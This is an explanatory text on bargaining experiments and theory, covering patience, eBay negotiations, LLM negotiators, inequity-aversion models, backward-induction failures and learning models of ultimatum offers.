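Almost all of these experiments imitate impatience by reducing the money available. In 2001, Paola Manzini instead delayed payment, so that an agreement in round 1 paid out the next day and one in round 2 a month later. She measured participants' discount factors and told first proposers their opponent's discount factor. The opening offers were essentially unrelated to the opponent's patience.

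Kim and colleagues thought that comparing individuals was the wrong test, because measured discount factors are unreliable and may be correlated with other traits. In *Patience Is Power* they instead assigned waiting times at random and showed them to both players. In the main groups, a refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and carried the 25 per cent risk of breakdown described earlier.

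Players with the shorter wait did better, whichever side made the first offer. Their advantage was clear in a variety of tests but small, averaging less than 3.5 per cent of the money. About half of first proposals were equal splits, and responders immediately accepted close to 75 per cent of first proposals.

Kim and colleagues tested only the direction of the difference, so they did not need to predict its size. Suppose their participants discounted as the students in Oslo and Copenhagen did, who valued money a week away at 0.87 and a month away at 0.836 of its value now. Multiplying by 0.75 for the risk of breakdown gives effective discount factors of 0.65 and 0.63. In the game without a deadline, a first proposer with the weekly wait would then keep 63 coins of 100, and one with the monthly wait 59, a predicted advantage of only about 4 coins. On these rough numbers, the observed effect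 of patience is not too small to fit the prediction. The level does not fit, since a proposer of either type should keep around 60 coins and half of them asked for 50.

Results from other groups indicated that the players were present-biased. When everyone's payments were delayed by an extra week, so that even an immediate agreement paid nothing that day, the advantage of the shorter wait was no longer significant. When both players had the same weekly wait but only one had the extra week's delay, the player with the delay did better. Present bias implies this result, whereas with a constant discount factor the extra week would make no difference.

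Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' discount factors afterwards. These were related to bargaining behaviour in the expected direction, but almost none of the relationships was statistically significant. Manzini had found much the same. What both sides can see about the cost of waiting seems to matter more than how patient either of them privately is. Schweighofer-Kodritsch's web page lists the August 2024 version as a working paper under revision for the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

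### Online sales

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign the discount factors and usually can't observe what a good is worth to the people bargaining over it. Without this information they can't calculate the predicted division, so they can only use field data to test whether shares change in the predicted direction.

The largest set of observed negotiations comes from eBay, where a buyer can answer a seller's listed price with an offer and the two can then exchange counteroffers. Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Bradley Larsen and Steven Tadelis (2020) studied more than 25 million of these negotiations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in their study, more patient buyers paid lower prices and experienced traders got more of the gain. Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose as the talks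 went on, and people haggled differently over expensive goods than over cheap ones.

Rubinstein's model implies the first of these findings, though the buyers may differ in more than patience. Kim and colleagues describe such field evidence as suggestive and at best weakly favourable. The gradual concessions fit a model with private information better than one with full information, in which the first offer would be accepted. Backus and his colleagues also saw traders return concession for concession and tend to meet halfway between the two latest offers, which fits neither model. Daniel Keniston and colleagues found the same tendency to meet halfway in data from several other real markets. A selfish player has no reason to treat the midpoint as special, especially when the other side chose one of the two offers that determine it.

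In 2025, economists published estimates of the effects of delay in millions of eBay negotiations. The longer a buyer or seller took to answer, the less likely the other was to make another counter-offer, and the fewer rounds the negotiation took. This was true even of delays under six hours and of cheap goods, where the interest lost by waiting is negligible, so the cost of waiting can't explain it. The economists think delay signals bargaining power, as in models where one side doesn't know how strong the other is.

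### Software negotiators

Companies have begun to let language models negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares the bargaining of nine such models with an equilibrium, in a game where a buyer who knows the demand for a product bargains with a seller who doesn't. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain through delay.

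The discount factors written into the models' instructions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the division that the experiment's design could explain. Patience therefore affected these players far more than it affected students in a laboratory. The division also depended on which company had built the model, a factor the theory does not include. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer got on average 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's, although the game was the same.

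## Adjusting the prediction for fairness and limited foresight

In Oslo and Copenhagen, average first offers stayed between 42 and 50 per cent whatever the theory predicted, and responders still refused many of them. Economists have three main explanations, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. Players may care how their winnings compare with the other player's. They may not work back from the last round. Or they may bring habits from everyday bargaining that the experiment does little to correct.

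### Disliking being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, kept the assumption that players reason well but changed what they want. In their model, a player values a division at

own money − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead).

A selfish player has an α and a β of zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so β is at most α. They also assume that β is below 1, because a player with a β of 1 would throw money away to reduce a lead. Bolton's *A Comparative Model of Bargaining* (1991) had earlier proposed a similar idea, that people bargain over both "absolute" money (cash) and "relative" money (the gap between the two players).

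In an ultimatum game over a total of 1, a responder who accepts a share s below one half ends up 1 − 2s behind, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. After a refusal both players have nothing, which is worth 0. She therefore refuses any offer below

α / (1 + 2α).

This threshold is 20 per cent if α is 1/3, 33 per cent if α is 1 and 44 per cent if α is 4. It never reaches one half. A proposer who knows the threshold offers exactly that share, unless his own β is above one half. In that case he offers an equal split, because each coin he gives away costs him one coin but reduces his lead by two.

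### Three games reworked

With more than one round, the responder still compares the offer with what she would get by refusing, but she now adjusts the value of both for fairness. If every player has an α of 1 and a β of 0, a player who gets less than the other values a division at twice their own money minus the other player's.

In a two-round game over 100 coins with discount factors of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2, selfish players would settle on an offer of 40.

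1. In round 2, player 2 can keep 75 coins and offer 25. Her coins are worth 30 in round 1 terms and his are worth 15. He gains 15 but is 15 behind, so he is indifferent and accepts.
2. Refusing in round 1 is therefore worth 30 to player 2.
3. An offer of s in round 1 is worth 2s − (100 − s) to her. Setting this equal to 30 gives s = 130/3, or 43.3 coins.

If both discount factors are 0.6, the player who responds in round 1 keeps two thirds of the coins when she proposes in round 2. That share is worth 40 coins to her in round 1, and the first offer is 140/3, or about 46.7.

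The three-round game with factors of 0.6 and 0.4 takes one more step. In round 3, player 1 has to give player 2 52.9 coins, because each coin has lost much more of its value for her than for him. He keeps 47.1 coins, worth 16.9. In round 2 she has to match that, so she offers him 35.6 coins. They are worth 21.4 to him, 4.4 less than the 25.8 that her own 64.4 coins are worth to her. The first offer is therefore 125.8/3, or 41.9 coins.

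| Game | Selfish players | α = 1 | Average offer in Oslo and Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, 0.6 and 0.4 | 16 | 41.9 | 43.4 |
| Two rounds, 0.6 and 0.4 | 40 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Two rounds, 0.6 and 0.6 | 60 | 46.7 | 45.4 |

When α is 1, an extra coin is worth three coins to a player who is behind, because it adds one coin to her money and narrows the gap by two. If refusing becomes three coins more attractive, the proposer therefore only has to add one coin to his offer, so the predictions move closer together.

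These numbers only illustrate the method, since nobody estimated an α of 1 from these games. The same value does worse in the two-round games that Güth and Tietz ran with a common δ, where it gives an offer of 36 per cent for a δ of 0.1 and 60 per cent for a δ of 0.9. Both are above the observed averages, the second by 19 points or more. Offers can exceed half because a responder who expects more than half by waiting is no longer behind, so her α has no effect. If player 2 has a β of one half, the 60 falls to 48, which is closer but uses a second adjustable number.

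Identical players would also never refuse, because every proposer would know exactly what the responder accepts. Responders refuse only if players differ and cannot recognise each other's type. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A selfish proposer then does best by offering a third. Nine in ten responders accept, so he keeps 60 of 100 coins on average, compared with 55.6 if he offers 44.4, which everyone accepts.

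Fehr and Schmidt also assume that 30 per cent of proposers are selfish, 30 per cent have a β of 0.25 and offer 44.4 per cent, and 40 per cent have a β of 0.6 and offer half. The average offer is then 43.3 per cent, close to the observed figure. This match is not an independent test of the model, because they chose these proportions to fit ultimatum games. The assumptions imply that responders refuse only 3 per cent of offers, far fewer than real responders do.

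### What it costs to punish

The threshold can also be expressed as a ratio of the two players' losses. A player who has less than the other will give up one coin if doing so makes the other lose at least (1 + α)/α coins, which is two coins when α is 1. If a player with α = 1 is offered 20 of 100 coins in an ultimatum game, she refuses, because the proposer loses 80 coins, or four for each coin she gives up.

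This explains why the extreme prediction worked in the flat-fee games, where a refusal cost the weaker player 25 times as much as the stronger one and could only widen the gap between their payoffs. But when Weg and Zwick let players quit, the weaker player could destroy the whole $20. With an α of 1, she would quit if offered less than a third, so the stronger player should ask for no more than about $13. That would explain why the option to quit lowered demands.

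In *What Price Fairness?*, Zwick and Chen (1998) varied the cost of refusing an offer. Pairs of students in Hong Kong divided 50 Hong Kong dollars, and each player paid a flat fee for every refusal. In theory, the outcome should depend mostly on which player had the lower fee. In the experiment, however, as players' own fees rose, high-fee players held out less for a fair division and low-fee players pressed their advantage less.

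Competition among responders can make it impossible for them to punish an unfair proposer. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in which one proposer faced several responders, and chance picked one of those who accepted. If any responder is willing to accept an offer of zero, the others cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing. By the fifth and last period, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept zero, and the average offer was 15 per cent. People who dislike inequality can therefore end up with a very unequal division even if their preferences stay the same.

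### Looking only one round ahead

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, examined how people reached their offers. Pairs played three-round games in which the amount shrank after each refusal. An equal split was $2.50 and the equilibrium offer was $1.25, which is what backward induction gives if the amount shrinks from $5 to $2.50 and then to $1.25. The software hid the amounts, let players uncover any of them as often as they liked, and recorded which ones they looked at and for how long.

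A player using backward induction should look first at the amount available in the last round, then work back to the earlier rounds. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, reports that participants taught the method tended to search this way. Untrained players did not, but those whose searches came closer to this pattern also made offers and responses closer to the equilibrium.

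To separate poor calculation from fairness, Johnson and colleagues had other participants bargain with a computer program that they knew followed the equilibrium strategy. These participants had no reason to envy the program or treat it fairly, and they did not have to worry that it would reject an offer of $1.25 out of spite.

| Who received the offer | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another participant | $2.11 |
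| The program | $1.84 |
| The program, after lessons in backward induction | $1.22 |

If people understood the game and only fairness kept them from the equilibrium, they would have offered the program $1.25 from the start. Playing against a program lowered the offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness caused some of it. When trained players bargained with untrained people, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

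Those shares should not be applied to other games. Participants may have inferred from the lessons what the experimenters hoped to see. A program that always plays the equilibrium also removes any doubt about which offers it will accept, and that doubt gives a selfish person a reason to offer a human more. More importantly, limited foresight cannot explain why responders refuse money in an ultimatum game or in the last round, when no later rounds remain.

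A model of limited foresight treats the last round that a player considers as final. A player who looks one round ahead sees the three-round game with factors of 0.6 and 0.4 as a two-round game and offers 40 instead of 16. This explains why adding a third round made almost no difference in Oslo and Copenhagen. Limited foresight alone predicts offers of 40, 40 and 60 for the three games in the table above, and the last prediction is badly wrong. Adding fairness with an α of 1 changes the predictions to 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7. These fit slightly better than the predictions from fairness alone, but the difference is too small to show that players looked only one round ahead.

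Larger sums of money may not overcome limited foresight. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns and can work out the best play by reasoning backwards. Contestants compete for a prize instead of dividing it, so fairness is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

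### Habits that cost little to keep

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated bargaining between players who make no calculations. Proposers and responders from large populations met at random to divide 40 coins. Strategies that earned more than the average became more common, and those that earned less became rarer.

Suppose nearly all proposers have come to offer 9 coins. A responder who would refuse 5 then does almost as well as one who would accept it, because hardly anyone offers 5. The empty threat to refuse 5 survives because responders rarely lose coins by it. It also keeps offers at 9, since a proposer who tried 5 would be refused too often.

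Two kinds of mistake disturb this balance. A few proposers misread the game and make low offers, which costs the refusers money and slowly reduces their number. A few responders also misread it and choose their thresholds at random, which brings refusers back. The final offer depends on which mistakes are more common. When proposers misread the game 1 per cent of the time, the usual final offer was 1 coin if responders misread it 0.01 per cent of the time, 3 coins at 0.1 per cent, 7 at 1 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent.

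Gale and colleagues argue that responders will make more mistakes than proposers because people are less attentive when less is at stake. If offers are near 1 coin, a responder's choice hardly affects what she earns, but a proposer can lose almost all of the 40 coins. When the researchers made mistakes depend on the stakes in this way, the final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they ran. But the offer stayed at 1 if every responder started out accepting 1 coin.

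A smaller version of the game shows why this happens. The proposer can offer an equal split of 2 coins each, which the responder always accepts, or try to keep 3 and offer 1. Trying for 3 is better on average only if more than two thirds of responders accept. Random mistakes push responders towards accepting half the time, which would give the proposer an average of 1.5 coins, so he prefers the safe 2. For the equal split to last, responders have to make mistakes about six times as often as proposers. If the greedy option were worth 5 coins, it would average 2.5 and the equal split would disappear. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* warns against treating such a small game as a simple substitute for the full one, and argues that small games are more useful when the analyst identifies them within the full game.

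An offer of 9 coins is 22.5 per cent of the total, about half of what people offer in practice. Gale and colleagues caution against giving this number much weight, because other assumptions about mistakes produce different numbers. They suggest that participants start with higher offers because both sides have some power in everyday bargaining. A shopper who refuses a price can go elsewhere, and someone who refuses a poor offer may gain a reputation for toughness. On this view, experiments end long before participants' everyday habits have adapted to the laboratory.

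Starting points and mistakes are hard to observe, so a supporter of this explanation can adjust them to fit almost any result. Gale and colleagues admit this, but say that fairness theories have the same problem and also fail to explain where ideas of fairness come from. In a related experiment by Binmore and others, early rounds steered groups towards different divisions, and the claim each group settled on predicted well what its members later called fair.

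People also use fairness norms to their own advantage. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. One player would win $20 if one of their tickets was drawn and the other only $5, so equal expected winnings required giving the second player 80 tickets. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually kept quiet, whereas someone simply trying to be fair would have revealed them, and most pairs settled on 50 tickets each.

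### Observations that separate the explanations

Behaviour in the Best Shot game, which Gale and colleagues discuss, is hard to explain with a fixed dislike of being behind. Two players can contribute to something they share, and only the larger contribution counts. If player 1 contributes little, player 2 can either contribute a lot, which leaves player 1 with 3.7 and player 2 with 0.4, or contribute little too, which leaves both with nothing. Player 2's choice is like responding to an ultimatum offer of 10 per cent. Anyone whose dislike of being behind (α) is above 0.12 should refuse it, yet in experiments by Vesna Prasnikar and Roth, people's behaviour was consistent with the unequal outcome.

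Gale and colleagues can explain it, because player 1 would contribute a lot only if player 2 were almost certain to refuse, and random mistakes do not produce that many refusers. Another possible reason is that player 2 did not think player 1's choice unkind, since his alternative was to take the 0.4 himself and leave her 3.7.

Sally Blount's experiment shows that the source of an offer affects whether people accept it. Some responders knew that a random device had made the offer, and others knew that the proposer had chosen it. Some people refused unequal offers in both cases, so inequality alone bothered them, but acceptance thresholds were significantly higher when a person had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α differs between the two situations. Their model can be used when people make the offers, but it combines dislike of unequal results and dislike of unkind intentions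 into one number.

Fairness does not fully explain behaviour even when there is only one round. In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, participants knew they were playing against computers, which copied the choices of people from an earlier wave. Behaviour was still far from the selfish equilibrium near the end, probably because of uncertainty about what the other side would do and incomplete learning.

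Slow learning poorly explains refusals, since experienced responders refuse more low offers than inexperienced ones. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that a preference for returning good or bad treatment in kind fitted their data best. Learning may still play a part. In *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003) gave proposers and responders different amounts of experience to test the prediction that proposers learn to avoid small offers faster than responders learn to accept them.

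Crawford also describes an experiment by Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues that counts against any model in which players care only about the final amounts of money and work backwards correctly. Proposers were less aggressive in the second round of a two-round game than in a one-round game with the same money at stake. In the two-round game an offer had already been refused, but under backward induction that should make no difference.

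### Choosing a prediction

The best prediction depends on who is bargaining and what a refusal would do:

- **Newcomers in a short game with a shrinking amount.** Start with an α of about 1 and let players look one round ahead. If the result is above one half, reduce it towards an equal split.
- **People trained in backward induction.** Use the ordinary solution if they know that the other side will follow it too. If they face untrained people, expect something in between.
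- **Several responders competing, or a weaker player who pays far more than the other for each refusal.** The selfish prediction is a good guide, as long as nobody can destroy the whole amount by quitting.
- **Patient players with no deadline.** Expect something near equal money payoffs, as Fanning and Kloosterman found.

To choose an offer, a proposer needs to know how likely each offer is to be accepted, and none of these models predicts that well. Acceptance rates from earlier games with similar people and rules are a better guide. The learning model is the least useful for predicting a particular division, but it gives a reason to look at local custom first, because an offer that people already expect may last a long time even if the threat that supports it is not credible.
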